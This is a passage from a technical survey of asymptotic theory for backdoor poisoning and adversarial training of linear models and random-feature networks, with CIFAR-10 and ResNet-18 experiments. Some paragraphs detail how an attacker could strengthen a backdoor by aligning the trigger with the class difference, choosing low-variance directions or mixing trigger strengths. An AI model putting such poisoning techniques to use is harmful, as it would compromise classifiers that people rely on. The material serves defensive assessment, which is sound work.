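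Each quantity has three curves. The first comes from logistic regression on the real images, averaged over 25 random seeds. The second comes from a Gaussian surrogate, a synthetic dataset of the same size drawn from Gaussians with the class means and covariance of the real training images. The third is the theoretical prediction for the same means and covariance.

This design separates two kinds of error. The surrogate satisfies the theorem's distributional assumption, so a gap between the surrogate and the theory is finite-size error. A gap between the real images and the surrogate arises because images are not Gaussian. (Loureiro and colleagues had already found that Gaussian mixtures can closely reproduce learning curves on real data, and *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) belongs to the research on why.)

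Flynn and colleagues report that all three curves match closely. Clean accuracy rises with α on the real images, and attack success peaks and then declines. This is good evidence that the limit is accurate enough at n = 9,600 to predict the shape of both curves. Its error in percentage points is less clear because the results appear only as plots, with no table of errors.

Some disagreement at that level would be normal. In the worked example with p = 3,072, the proxy's covariance suggests that retraining on fresh data would change attack success by about one percentage point and clean accuracy by a few tenths. These figures are rough because the theorem does not cover fluctuations that small. Testing the attack on about 1,200 airplanes per run adds a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The 25 runs also reuse the same 12,000 images, so their spread understates the variation between independent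 datasets.

The surrogate has a subtler bias because, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean, the squared length of the estimated μ is too large by about κ, or 0.32 here, in units of the within-class noise. If the true squared length were 1, the best possible accuracy would be 84% on the real data and 87% on the surrogate. The ridge penalty should reduce this effect, but the procedure that Flynn and colleagues describe doesn't correct for it. Because the theory uses the same estimated mean, the bias can't create a gap between theory and surrogate. It would appear only in the comparison with real images, where an analyst could mistake it for a failure of the Gaussian assumption.

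Flynn and colleagues also solve the equations for the CIFAR-10 means and covariance to measure the noise floor. It makes up 19.67% of σ², and the class-mean direction accounts for almost all of the rest. They do not state the α used for this figure, and they give the poisoned share as 5% in one place and 10% in another. Removing the floor from a classifier with 80% accuracy would raise its accuracy to about 82.6%. The floor has a smaller effect on the slope. For the same classifier, a 10% increase in h_μ with ζ held fixed adds only 0.4 points.

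A separate synthetic test of the prediction about directions uses the squared loss, 300 features and 5,000 samples, 20% of them poisoned. Over eight repetitions, the measured h_v agrees with the theory and falls as the variance along the trigger increases. At κ = 0.06, this is an easier setting for the limit than CIFAR-10.

### ResNet-18

Flynn and colleagues repeat the image experiment with ResNet-18, a convolutional neural network, again over 25 runs. Clean accuracy rises with α, and attack success peaks at a finite α. To test the third prediction, they use 20 eigenvectors of the image covariance as triggers, with training and test strengths both at 0.5. They find that low-variance directions work best.

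The results agree with the theory only in shape. The theory gives no curve for ResNet-18, and a deep network has no obvious value of κ to put into the formula. The experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism. Clean accuracy might rise in a deep network because stronger triggers make poisoned images easier to distinguish from clean ones, without the kind of noise floor the linear theory describes. An assessor could reasonably use these results to decide which trigger strengths and directions to test on a deep network, but not to predict how often an attack will succeed.

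### Assumptions that an attacker can break

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the justification for using it at n = 9,600 comes from the surrogate experiment. Several of the squared-loss results also require α to stay within a fixed range as n grows, which excludes triggers whose strength increases with dataset size. This restriction matters little for images, because changing all 12 values of the patch from black to full brightness gives a strength of only 3.5.

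A more serious restriction is the assumption that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to μ and remains so after any number of multiplications by C. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√p, or 0.018 for these images. In the worked example, at α = 4.5, an overlap of 0.018 towards the positive class raises attack success by only about half a percentage point.

Ordinary triggers can overlap with the difference between classes more than random ones do. If two classes differed by a uniform change in brightness, a corner patch that brightens 12 of 3,072 values would have a cosine of 0.06 with that difference, while a faint tint over the whole image could have a cosine near 1. If an attacker in the worked example designs a trigger with a cosine of 0.3, attack success at α = 4.5 rises from 51% to 62% and clean accuracy from 74.6% to 75.9%, both of which help the attacker.

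Part of that gain requires no poisoning, because a trigger that points towards the positive class also pushes inputs over the boundary of a clean classifier. In the example, the clean classifier misclassifies 47% of negative samples when the test trigger has a cosine of 0.3, compared with 24% when the trigger is orthogonal. Seddik and Seddik, whose exact formulas cover any overlap, point out that this is not really a backdoor. The distinction matters for finding the cause, but a misclassified input does the same harm in either case.

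The first prediction fails when the overlap is in the other direction. The general squared-loss formula in Flynn and colleagues' appendix keeps the overlap term, and differentiating it at α = 0 shows that h_μ initially rises if the trigger leans towards the positive class and falls if it leans towards the negative class. An assessor who expects clean accuracy to increase with trigger strength could therefore be wrong about a trigger that an attacker designed. Similarly, the lowest-variance eigenvector is the most damaging direction only among triggers that are nearly orthogonal to μ, and a trigger along μ may do more damage.

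The ranking of directions also measures the size of a trigger only by its length. A trigger of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image changes each value by about 2 levels out of 255, while a trigger of the same length confined to a corner patch changes each of the patch's 12 values by about 37. An attacker who can edit image files might prefer the spread-out pattern because it is harder to see, but an attacker limited to a physical sticker can't produce it.

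Flynn and colleagues assume that every poisoned sample has the same trigger strength α. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (2025) shows that an attacker can gain by mixing strengths. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the best attack with a single training opacity had a success rate of 10.61% at its least favourable test opacity. Mixing training triggers of opacity 1.0 and 0.1 raised that worst case to 92.77%. The peak in α is thus the best an attacker can do with one strength, and a defender should not treat it as a limit on the attack. The theorem of Loureiro and colleagues allows any fixed number of Gaussian clouds, so an analyst could extend the linear theory to mixed strengths by adding one cloud for each strength.

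The formula covers only linear classifiers, and no choice of clouds would make up for that. Seddik and Seddik add to a linear model a single quadratic term that responds to the size of the input's component along one direction. When that direction matches the trigger, poisoned samples activate the term, which then acts as a trigger detector. In their experiment based on the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, attack success was 97% with the quadratic term and 15% without it. They set the direction to its ideal value instead of training it, which favours the attacker. When they trained it by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger still reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. An assessor who applies the linear formula to a network that learns its own features may therefore greatly underestimate the attack, even where the formula is almost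 exact for linear models.

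## Adversarial training of linear models and random-feature networks

The standard defence against evasion attacks is adversarial training, in which the defender perturbs each training input as harmfully as an attacker could and fits the model to the results. For a linear classifier with weights w, the defender solves

min over w of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of loss(y_i · wᵀ(x_i + δ_i))

where δ_i is the perturbation of the i-th input and ε is the attack budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's choice and the outer minimum is the defender's. The defender picks a training budget, which need not equal the budget that a real attacker has later.

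### Why linear models have exact limits

The inner maximum is usually the hard part, but for a linear classifier it has a formula. If the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε (an ℓ2 attack), the score wᵀx changes by at most ε‖w‖. The attacker achieves this by moving the input straight along w, in the direction that hurts. Every sample's margin therefore falls by the same amount, and the problem becomes

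min over w of Σ_i loss(y_i · wᵀx_i − ε‖w‖)

With the attacker's maximization eliminated, the remaining problem is convex and depends on the training inputs only through the scores wᵀx_i, so the min-max theorem used for least squares applies.

For other attacks, the same formula holds with a different norm of w. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. In general, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w, the largest score change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause.

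Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, use the same idea for squared error. The attacker increases each absolute residual by ε‖w‖. With independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the average squared error under attack is

A = R + 2√(2/π) · εL√R + ε²L²

where R is the squared error on clean inputs and L is the length of w. This formula is exact at every n and p. Finite-size error enters only through the predictions of R and L.

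### How the budget has to scale

When features have variance 1, the standard deviation of a linear score is ‖w‖₂. An ℓ2 attack with a fixed budget reduces the margin by a fixed multiple of that standard deviation, so its relative effect doesn't depend on the number of features p. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin in proportion to ‖w‖₁, which is about 0.8√p times ‖w‖₂ when the weights are spread over all the features, so a fixed ℓ∞ budget does more damage as p grows. For this reason, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) divides the ℓ∞ budget by √p.

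Suppose a classifier's average margin is 1 standard deviation, which gives a clean error of 16%, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1 standard deviations. With p = 100 features, the margin falls by 0.8 and the error under attack is 42%. With p = 10,000, it falls by 8 and the attack practically always succeeds. If the budget per feature instead shrank as 1/p, the attack would have no effect in the limit. The limit is useful for evaluating the defence only if the budget per feature is proportional to 1/√p.

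To apply the formula to a single dataset, one multiplies the actual ℓ∞ budget, in standard deviations per feature, by √p and enters the result. In general, the budget must scale as p to the power 1/2 − 1/r, where r is the exponent of the dual norm (1 for ℓ∞ attacks and 2 for ℓ2). Vilucchio and colleagues state this assumption with the sign of the power reversed. The error makes no difference for ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ it would let the budget grow as √p, which is inconsistent with the formulas in their theorem.

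### When the defence costs accuracy

In regression, a defender has to give up some clean accuracy even with unlimited data. Take true coefficients of length 1, label noise of variance 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, the test budget that Javanmard and colleagues use. The formula for A gives:

| Model | Clean squared error | Squared error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True coefficients | 1.00 | 2.05 |
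| True coefficients shrunk by 48% | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| Always predict zero | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The middle row shows the best possible performance under attack. The true coefficients do worse under attack than a model that ignores its input, because the attacker can exploit every unit of weight.

The best robust model is a shrunken one, and this follows from the formula. Setting the gradient of A to zero gives the equation for ridge regression with unlimited data and the penalty

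λ = (ε² + 0.8ε√R/L) / (1 + 0.8εL/√R)

where 0.8 stands for √(2/π). In the example λ is 0.93, and dividing the true coefficients by 1.93 gives the shrinkage in the table.

With limited data (κ above 1), Javanmard and colleagues find that a small or moderate training budget lowers the clean error. Shrinkage explains this too, because it suppresses weights that fit noise. The benefit fades as the number of samples grows. At κ = 0.1, the clean error barely changes for very small budgets, then rises as the budget grows. Ordinary least squares has a peak in clean error at κ = 1, and adversarial training moves this peak to higher κ. After testing only at small κ, a defender could therefore conclude that the defence always reduces accuracy, or the opposite after testing only at large κ.

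Classification need not involve a trade-off at all. Take two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and independent features of variance 1. Under an ℓ2 attack the error is

robust error = Φ(ε − ‖μ‖ cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and μ. Clean error is the same formula with ε = 0, so whatever brings w closer to μ improves both. In this setting, Taheri and colleagues find that a larger training budget always lowers both errors. The loss they use ignores samples whose margins are already large enough. A larger budget reduces the margins, so more samples influence the weights and w moves towards a plain average of the samples multiplied by their labels. That average is a good estimate of the direction of μ when the features are independent.

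Under ℓ∞ attacks, by contrast, there is a best training budget, which is typically larger than the attacker's budget and falls as the number of samples per feature grows. A defender who matches the training budget to the expected attack may therefore be training too weakly, especially with little data.

### Which directions the attacker can use

The previous examples treat all features alike. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the features into blocks that differ in variance, relevance to the label and how far the attacker can move them. The defender then chooses which blocks to protect.

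With only one block, adversarial training provably changes the clean and robust errors by at most a constant times κ once κ is small. The defence therefore has almost no effect on either error when data is plentiful and the features are uniform. With several blocks, its effect can persist however much data the defender has.

Whether protection reduces accuracy depends on how the attack lines up with the true weights. If the attacker mainly moves features that are irrelevant to the label, the defender can give those features weights close to zero, which defeats the attack without reducing accuracy. In the calculations of Tanner and colleagues, a large enough training budget removes nearly all the extra error that such an attack causes. If the attacker moves features that the classifier needs, protection reduces accuracy and the defender has to tune the training budget.

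The defender can also choose the penalty on the weights. Vilucchio and colleagues show that a penalty based on the dual norm of the attack can improve both accuracy and robustness, and that the choice of penalty matters more when the attack is stronger and when data are scarce. Against an ℓ∞ attack, this means penalising ‖w‖₁ instead of the usual squared length, because the attack's effect in the closed form grows with ‖w‖₁.

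In all these results, robust error counts some perturbations that change the correct answer. Suppose that the true label is the sign of a linear score with variance 1, and that a classifier has learned this rule perfectly. An attacker who can shift the score by 0.5 can change the classifier's output on 38% of inputs, but in each case the true label changes too. In 2025, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro derived exact limits for attacks that leave the true label unchanged. They found that vulnerability to such attacks grows as models become more overparameterised. If only these attacks count, the perfect classifier's error is zero rather than 38%, so an assessor should check which definition a predicted robust error uses.

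### The reversal when samples are few

In 2023, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang showed that adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when samples are few. This seems to contradict the regression result, where the defence helped more when data were scarce. A small model of the kind they analysed shows how both can be true and whether the proportional limit captures the reversal.

Let one feature carry the whole signal, with value r for positive samples and −r for negative ones. The other features are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the label. The attacker can change only the signal feature, by up to ε. The defender trains with a budget t < r and chooses the weights that maximize the minimum margin.

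From the defender's point of view, the attack reduces the signal from r to r − t. Let γ be the largest minimum margin that the noise features could achieve on their own. If γ is positive, the best ratio of signal weight to noise weight is (r − t)/γ, and

robust error = Φ(−(r − ε)(r − t)/γ)

A larger training budget always increases this error, because adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the only useful feature and make up the lost margin by fitting noise.

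In the proportional limit, γ depends only on κ. It solves κ = E[(γ + Z)₊²], where Z is a standard normal variable and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. For r = 2 and an attacker with ε = 1, the results are:

| Features per sample κ | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, training budget 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 17% |
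| 1 | 0.001% | 1.7% |
| below 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The reversal is large at κ = 5 and vanishes below κ = 0.5, where there are too many samples for the noise features to separate the classes. It therefore appears in the proportional limit, which depends on κ, but not in the classical limit, where κ is zero. Finite-size error is comparatively small. At n = 200 and p = 1,000, the two errors in the κ = 5 row vary by only about half a percentage point across datasets.

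The attack a theorem assumes determines whether it predicts the reversal. The attack in this model penalises only the useful weight, while an ℓ2 attack penalises the length of the whole weight vector, much of which comes from noise when samples are few. An assessor who applied the ℓ2 result of Taheri and colleagues to an attack on the signal would predict an improvement where the defence does harm. More data would not reveal the mistake, because the ℓ2 formula is correct for its own attack at every κ.

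### Random features and an approximate inner maximum

A linear model has one weight per input feature, so its size is tied to the data dimension d. In a random-feature network, the number of trained weights N can differ from d. The first layer has N neurons with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second layer. With n training samples, the network has κ = N/n random features per sample.

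*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) derives the limit for such networks as N, n and d grow in proportion. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the attack is ℓ2. Without an attacker, enlarging the network eventually reduces the error, which is lowest at infinite size, but this often stops being true under attack. At three samples per input dimension and an attack budget of 1 or more, the adversarially trained network does worse than always predicting zero, whatever its size. A defender who enlarges a model because clean error keeps falling could be making it more vulnerable.

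The proof needs an extra approximation because the neurons are nonlinear. Each neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and a constant otherwise (plus a fixed shift), so the network is linear as long as no neuron switches between the two states. The proof assumes that the attack causes no switches. At d = 100 and N = 300, a perturbation of length 1 changes the neurons' inputs by at most about 0.16 in root mean square, and roughly 13% of neurons have an input within 0.16 of zero. At d = 10,000 and N = 30,000, the inputs change less, and the corresponding share is about 1.3%. The approximation is therefore plausible for large networks, but it isn't obviously safe at d = 100.

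Hassani and Javanmard bound the error of this step by a constant times log(d)/d^(1/6). If the constant were 1, the bound would be 2.1 at d = 100, in units where the labels have a standard deviation of about 1.2. It would increase until d reached about 400 and fall below 0.1 only at around d = 2 × 10¹⁵. A later step replaces the attack's effect on each sample with an average, and its error bound shrinks only as one over the square root of a logarithm. As with ridge regression, the proof establishes the limit but gives no useful error bound at realistic sizes.

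### What the simulations can detect

The evidence for using these formulas at finite sizes therefore comes from simulation. The main comparisons use synthetic Gaussian data:

| Model | Size of the simulation | Description of the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, ℓ2 attack | p = 1,000, several values of n | "rather close" |
| Linear classification, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | p = 200, several values of n | "tight" |
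| Random features, ℓ2 attack | d = 100, n = 300, several values of N | "excellent" |
| Linear classification with feature blocks | p = 1,000, several values of n | "good" |

All four comparisons are plots of simulated points against theoretical curves, with no number given for the gap between them. The plots are convincing evidence that the theory gets the shape of the curves right, including the positions of peaks and crossovers, but they are less informative about small errors.

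A calculation suggests that such an experiment could detect a systematic error of one percentage point. With n = p = 200, ‖μ‖ = 1 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the averaging classifier described above has a robust error of about 42%, which varies by 1.2 points between training sets. Taheri and colleagues test each model on 3,000 inputs, which adds about 0.9 points of sampling error, and average 20 runs in their main experiments. For this classifier, the average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points.

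The random-feature comparison is harder to interpret. Hassani and Javanmard give the number of trials as 20 in the text and 100 in the caption, which changes the standard error by a factor of more than two. An assessor who repeats the experiment should also compute the attack by searching over input perturbations on the actual network, because an attack derived from the linear approximation would agree with the theory even if neurons switched on or off often enough to make that approximation inaccurate.

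### Training that has not converged

The limits so far describe the exact minimum of the training problem. In practice, a defender usually runs stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each sample or small batch, and may stop early. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) predicts the robust error throughout a run of streaming SGD, in which each update uses one new sample. The data come from two Gaussian classes whose covariances share the same eigenvectors. The prediction comes from a system of differential equations that uses the actual means and covariances, so it can describe a particular data model in more detail than κ alone.

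For squared loss and a single Gaussian class, Sabelli shows that adversarial training behaves like ordinary SGD with a ridge penalty and learning rate that change during training. The ratio of the weight length to the square root of the clean error, L/√R, controls both and also determines λ in the formula above. If this ratio converges, the weights approach a ridge regression solution.

When labels have no noise, ordinary least squares can use a constant learning rate that steadily brings the weights closer to the solution, but Sabelli shows that no constant rate guarantees this under adversarial training. An assessor who applies a formula for the exact minimum to a model trained at a constant rate may therefore mistake optimiser error for an effect of finite p.

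By Sabelli's theorem, the robust error stays close to the prediction with "overwhelming probability", meaning that the chance of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. This is much stronger than convergence in probability, but it does not by itself give a numerical error at p = 1,000. In Sabelli's simulations of both least squares and logistic regression, individual runs gather around the predicted curve as the dimension increases.

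### What this leaves open for deep networks

The closed form gives every input the same worst perturbation, apart from its sign, so an attacker who knows w can compute it without searching. In a deep network, the most damaging direction varies from input to input, and a defender can only approximate the inner maximum by searching. If the search is weak, training may make the network robust to that search but leave it vulnerable to a better one. Linear theory can't predict the size of this gap in robustness, because the gap is zero in a linear model, where the inner maximum is known exactly.

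Deep networks also learn their features, which the random-feature model fixes before training. Adversarial training can change which properties of an image a deep network responds to, so the finding that larger random-feature models can be less robust may not carry over. Hassani and Javanmard cite experiments that agree with their result, in which wider networks were more accurate but often less stable under perturbation. They also cite proofs that a model needs many parameters to fit its training data smoothly, but reply that a robust model may not need to fit the data exactly.

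Some of the patterns found in linear models also appear in real systems. Javanmard and colleagues point to experiments on neural networks in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few samples and reduced it when there were many. Tanner and colleagues report behaviour similar to their block model on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. As with the backdoor experiments on ResNet-18, this qualitative agreement can help an assessor choose what to test, such as different sample sizes and attacks on the features that carry the signal. It doesn't justify transferring a robust error, a best training budget or a threshold in κ to a deep network.

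## Data that are not Gaussian

Real features are rarely Gaussian. Pixel values are bounded, and many other features are counts or binary values. Formulas derived for Gaussian data often work anyway, as they did for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, but they can also fail badly.

### Why Gaussian formulas fit other data

A linear classifier's output depends on an input only through its score, the weighted sum of the features. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many weakly dependent terms of similar size is nearly Gaussian even if the terms are not. For example, if a classifier gives equal weight to 1,000 independent features that each equal +1 or −1, the probability that the score falls below any given threshold is within about 1.3 percentage points of the Gaussian value.

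The condition for Gaussian universality is therefore a claim about scores, not about features. Let x be an input from one class, and let g be a Gaussian vector with the same mean and covariance. The condition is that for every bounded, smooth function f,

E[f(wᵀx)] − E[f(wᵀg)] → 0

uniformly over a set of weight vectors w that contains the trained weights. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* shows that if this holds within each class, the limiting training and test errors depend only on the class means and covariances.

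Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that nobody can check this condition from the data distribution alone, because it involves the trained weights. This matters because training moves the weights toward directions that separate the classes, and the data may be far from Gaussian in those directions.

Several things can break the condition:

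- One dominant feature. If a single yes/no feature accounts for half of the score's variance, the score stays non-Gaussian however many small features surround it.
- Strong dependence. Suppose that a shared factor, such as lighting, gives every pair of the 3,072 values in an image a correlation of 0.01. In a sum with equal weights, that factor accounts for 97% of the variance, so the score has nearly the same distribution as the factor.
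- A discrete factor that lines up with the weights, such as which of two subtypes an input belongs to. The scores then form separate clumps.
- Heavy tails, in particular when a random multiplier scales the whole input.

A common multiplier scales the entire sum, so no choice of weights can average it out. Suppose the noise variance is 0.5 for 90% of inputs and 5.5 for the rest, which averages to 1. For a classifier with a mean margin of 2, the Gaussian formula gives an error of 2.3%, close to the true 2.2%. For a stronger classifier with a mean margin of 3, it gives 0.13%, but the true error is 1.0%. An assessor who validated the formula on the first classifier and then applied it to the second would underestimate the error by a factor of more than seven.

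### Linear factor mixtures

Mai and Liao study a data model that is only slightly more general than two Gaussian clouds. Each input is a sum of p independent factors:

x = Σ_k (y·s_k + e_k) v_k

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v_k is a fixed direction, s_k is the strength of the signal in factor k, and e_k is symmetric noise with variance 1. A small, fixed number q of the factors are informative, with s_k above zero. The others contain only noise, in directions orthogonal to the informative ones. If all the noise is Gaussian, this is the usual Gaussian mixture.

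For a classifier trained with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, Mai and Liao prove that in the proportional limit the score of a new input has the same distribution as

r = m·y + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q + σZ

where Z is standard Gaussian and ψ_k measures how far the trained weights point along informative direction k. All the uninformative factors have merged into Z, so their distributions no longer matter. The informative factors are too few to average out, and each keeps its own shape. Mai and Liao conclude that accuracy matches the Gaussian prediction if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian.

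In their simulations, whether the noise was Gaussian mattered only for the informative factor. With 200 features, 600 samples and one informative factor of strength √2, replacing the Gaussian noise in the other 199 factors with uniform noise did not change the distribution of scores. When only the informative factor had uniform noise, the distribution changed and followed their formula on a million test inputs.

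Mai and Liao plot their results without tabulating the errors, but the size of the error can be calculated in a simple case. Under a very strong ridge penalty, the trained weights point along the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With orthonormal directions v_k and one informative factor of strength s, this gives m = s², ψ₁ = s and σ² = κ. The table uses s = √2 and compares Gaussian noise in that factor with noise that is always +1 or −1. Both cases have the same means and covariances. The attack columns allow an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, which lowers every margin by 0.5‖w‖.

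| κ | Clean error, Gaussian prediction | Clean error, ±1 factor | Error under attack, Gaussian prediction | Error under attack, ±1 factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15.9% | 17.4% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 12.4% | 14.0% | 26% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.33 | 9.5% | 7.8% | 21% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 36% |

At κ = 0.05, the Gaussian formula greatly overestimates clean error and predicts only half of the true error under attack. This happens because the ±1 factor splits each class into two clumps, one far from the decision boundary and one close to it. With little estimation noise, both clumps are on the correct side, so there are almost no clean errors. But a modest perturbation pushes most of the nearer clump across the boundary.

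The row for κ = 0.5 is the most likely to mislead an assessor, because the clean errors agree to within 0.1 points while the errors under attack differ by nine points. It also shows why the "only if" in Mai and Liao's condition needs careful reading. They prove only that the scores are not Gaussian, and a non-Gaussian score can still produce the Gaussian error rate by coincidence.

### An error that survives the limit

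Every figure in the table is a limiting value, so increasing n and p together would not close the gaps. Collecting more samples of the same features lowers κ, which widens the gap in clean error from 0.1 points at κ = 0.5 to 7.9 points at κ = 0.05.

If a prediction is wrong because the real data are not Gaussian, a larger simulation on Gaussian data, including a Gaussian surrogate, would still appear to confirm it. Only a comparison with the real data would show the error.

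### What the loss function changes

In the backdoor analysis, the slope of the loss determines how strongly each training sample influences the weights. Under the squared loss, this slope is linear in the score, so the equations for the weights involve only the means and variances of the factors. The slope of the logistic loss is nonlinear, so the equations depend on the full distribution of each informative factor.

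Mai and Liao show that, within their model, a classifier trained on real data has the same accuracy on real test inputs as one trained on the Gaussian equivalent if and only if the informative noise is Gaussian or the loss is squared. Even with squared loss, the real inputs can be non-Gaussian, so the error rate on them can still differ from the Gaussian prediction.

For a classifier trained with the squared loss, an assessor can therefore keep the Gaussian equations for the weights and change only the last step, using the measured distribution of the informative factors in the formula for r. For the backdoor model, this suggests that the predicted alignments h_μ and h_v should be more reliable than the success rate computed from them with Φ.

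The squared loss also prevents the classifier from exploiting non-Gaussian structure. Mai and Liao find that logistic regression is more accurate than the squared loss with the best possible penalty on data with one informative factor that takes the values ±1. Logistic regression has no such advantage on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances, so someone who relied on the Gaussian theory to choose a loss would have chosen the less accurate one.

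When the data include a random multiplier, the covariance is no longer enough to determine the limit, even under the squared loss. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, find that the limiting equations then contain two averages over the distribution of the multiplier, both of which an analyst can estimate from the dataset.

Mai and Liao test their conditions on Fashion-MNIST with 512 training images. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to look for informative factors. For coats against sandals, the two leading components have strongly asymmetric distributions, and accuracy on real images differs clearly from accuracy on the Gaussian equivalent. For dresses against sneakers, the components look close to Gaussian and the two accuracies are much closer. The squared loss also behaves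 as predicted. When it is used for coats against sandals, training on synthetic Gaussian data gives practically the same accuracy on real test images as training on real images, whereas the results differ with the logistic loss.

This is fairly good evidence that the conditions are useful outside the model. It does not test the theorem itself, which assumes independent factors with symmetric noise, and the leading principal components need not be the ones that determine the label. Mai and Liao also point out that an earlier experiment supporting universality, in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models*, used a classifier trained on images from a generative network rather than the original Fashion-MNIST images.

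### Weights, scores and performance

Researchers use "universality" for several different properties. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three:

- Universality of the weights: across random training sets, the trained weights behave like a Gaussian vector.
- Universality of the scores: the score of a fresh input is Gaussian.
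- Universality of performance: the error is the same as on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance.

The weights are the easiest case, because they result from many small pulls by individual samples. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume this property and know of no counterexample in the proportional regime. Under their assumptions, the score of a new input behaves like

xᵀμ* + α*Z

where μ* is the average of the trained weights over training sets, and α*Z is Gaussian noise from the randomness in training. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when xᵀμ* is. Gaussian weights are not enough, since a ±1 factor that lines up with μ* remains a ±1 factor.

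Performance can nevertheless agree when scores do not. Suppose that the true label is θᵀx plus noise of variance σ². For any fixed weights w, the average squared error on new inputs is

(w − θ)ᵀ E[xxᵀ] (w − θ) + σ²

The squared error depends on the distribution of x only through E[xxᵀ], which the mean and covariance of x determine. If training also uses the squared loss, the mean and covariance of the trained weights depend on the same quantities. The prediction for the squared error is then correct whatever the distribution of the scores.

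This argument works only if the training loss and the test measure are both squared. Error rates, attack success rates and false positive rates all count scores on one side of a threshold, so they depend on the shape of the score distribution. In the table above, at κ = 0.05, the Gaussian and ±1 data give the same average squared error but clean error rates of 8.1% and 0.2%, respectively. Agreement on squared error is therefore weak evidence for most security predictions.

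Yaakoubi and colleagues test the training side by gradually changing the loss from squared to absolute error, on data with two-peaked features. With pure squared loss, the Gaussian surrogate predicts the test error correctly, although the scores are visibly non-Gaussian. With any absolute error in the mixture, the prediction fails. They use only 30 features and 50 samples, so the experiment alone cannot show that the gap persists at larger sizes. The theoretical argument that it persists relies on an unproved conjecture that the min-max comparison used for Gaussian data extends to other well-behaved distributions. In its favour, the conjecture leads to the equations that Mai and Liao proved by a different method, and to the standard formula for ridge regression. The assumptions also exclude inputs scaled by a random multiplier, because their lengths vary too much.

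### The same images, with different labels

Two experiments on MNIST seem to contradict each other. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images through random features and found that training errors followed the predictions for Gaussian data. Yaakoubi and colleagues used raw MNIST pixels and found that the scores were not Gaussian. A Gaussian surrogate predicted performance badly, but their corrected formula was accurate.

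The labels probably explain much of the difference. Pesce and colleagues generated theirs from a random direction, which has almost no overlap with the clusters in the images. Their theory shows that a single Gaussian gives the right errors for such labels when the clusters share one covariance, but that even a small correlation between the label direction and the cluster means makes those errors wrong. Large differences between the clusters' covariances can also make them wrong. Yaakoubi and colleagues instead put the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other, so each class contains two clusters that the trained weights may treat differently. Real classification tasks resemble the second experiment more than the first, so an assessor can learn little about a deployed classifier from a successful test with random labels.

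A model can also create a non-Gaussian factor from Gaussian inputs. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random-feature networks when the numbers of samples and features both grow as the square of the input dimension d. That is enough data to learn a quadratic function of a single direction. The score then contains the square of one Gaussian variable, and averaging does not make that term Gaussian. In simulations at d = 50 with 1,250 samples, the Gaussian prediction fails when either the training loss or the test loss is something other than squared loss. The Gaussian prediction is the same for a target spread over many directions, and it is correct in that case.

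Earlier proofs had established Gaussian equivalence for such networks when samples and features grow only in proportion to d. But 1,250 samples in 50 dimensions can be written as 25d or as d²/2, and the dataset does not determine which limit applies. Wen and colleagues correct the theory by adding a few non-Gaussian components to an otherwise Gaussian model, which works if the analyst knows which directions matter.

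### When an attacker supplies some of the data

None of these papers tests an attacker, so the following is reasoning from their conditions.

A backdoor attack violates the Gaussian condition because the trigger is either present or absent, and every poisoned sample has the attacker's label, which makes the trigger a discrete, informative factor. Flynn and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling the poisoned samples as a separate Gaussian, but a defender who doesn't know about the poisoning can't do that. In the worked backdoor example with a trigger of strength 4.5, about 91% of the samples labelled positive are centred at 0 along the trigger direction and 9% at 4.5. A single Gaussian fitted to that class has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.6, and no longer shows two separate groups. Training on this surrogate instead of the original data should give nearly the same weights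 with the squared loss, but may not with the logistic loss.

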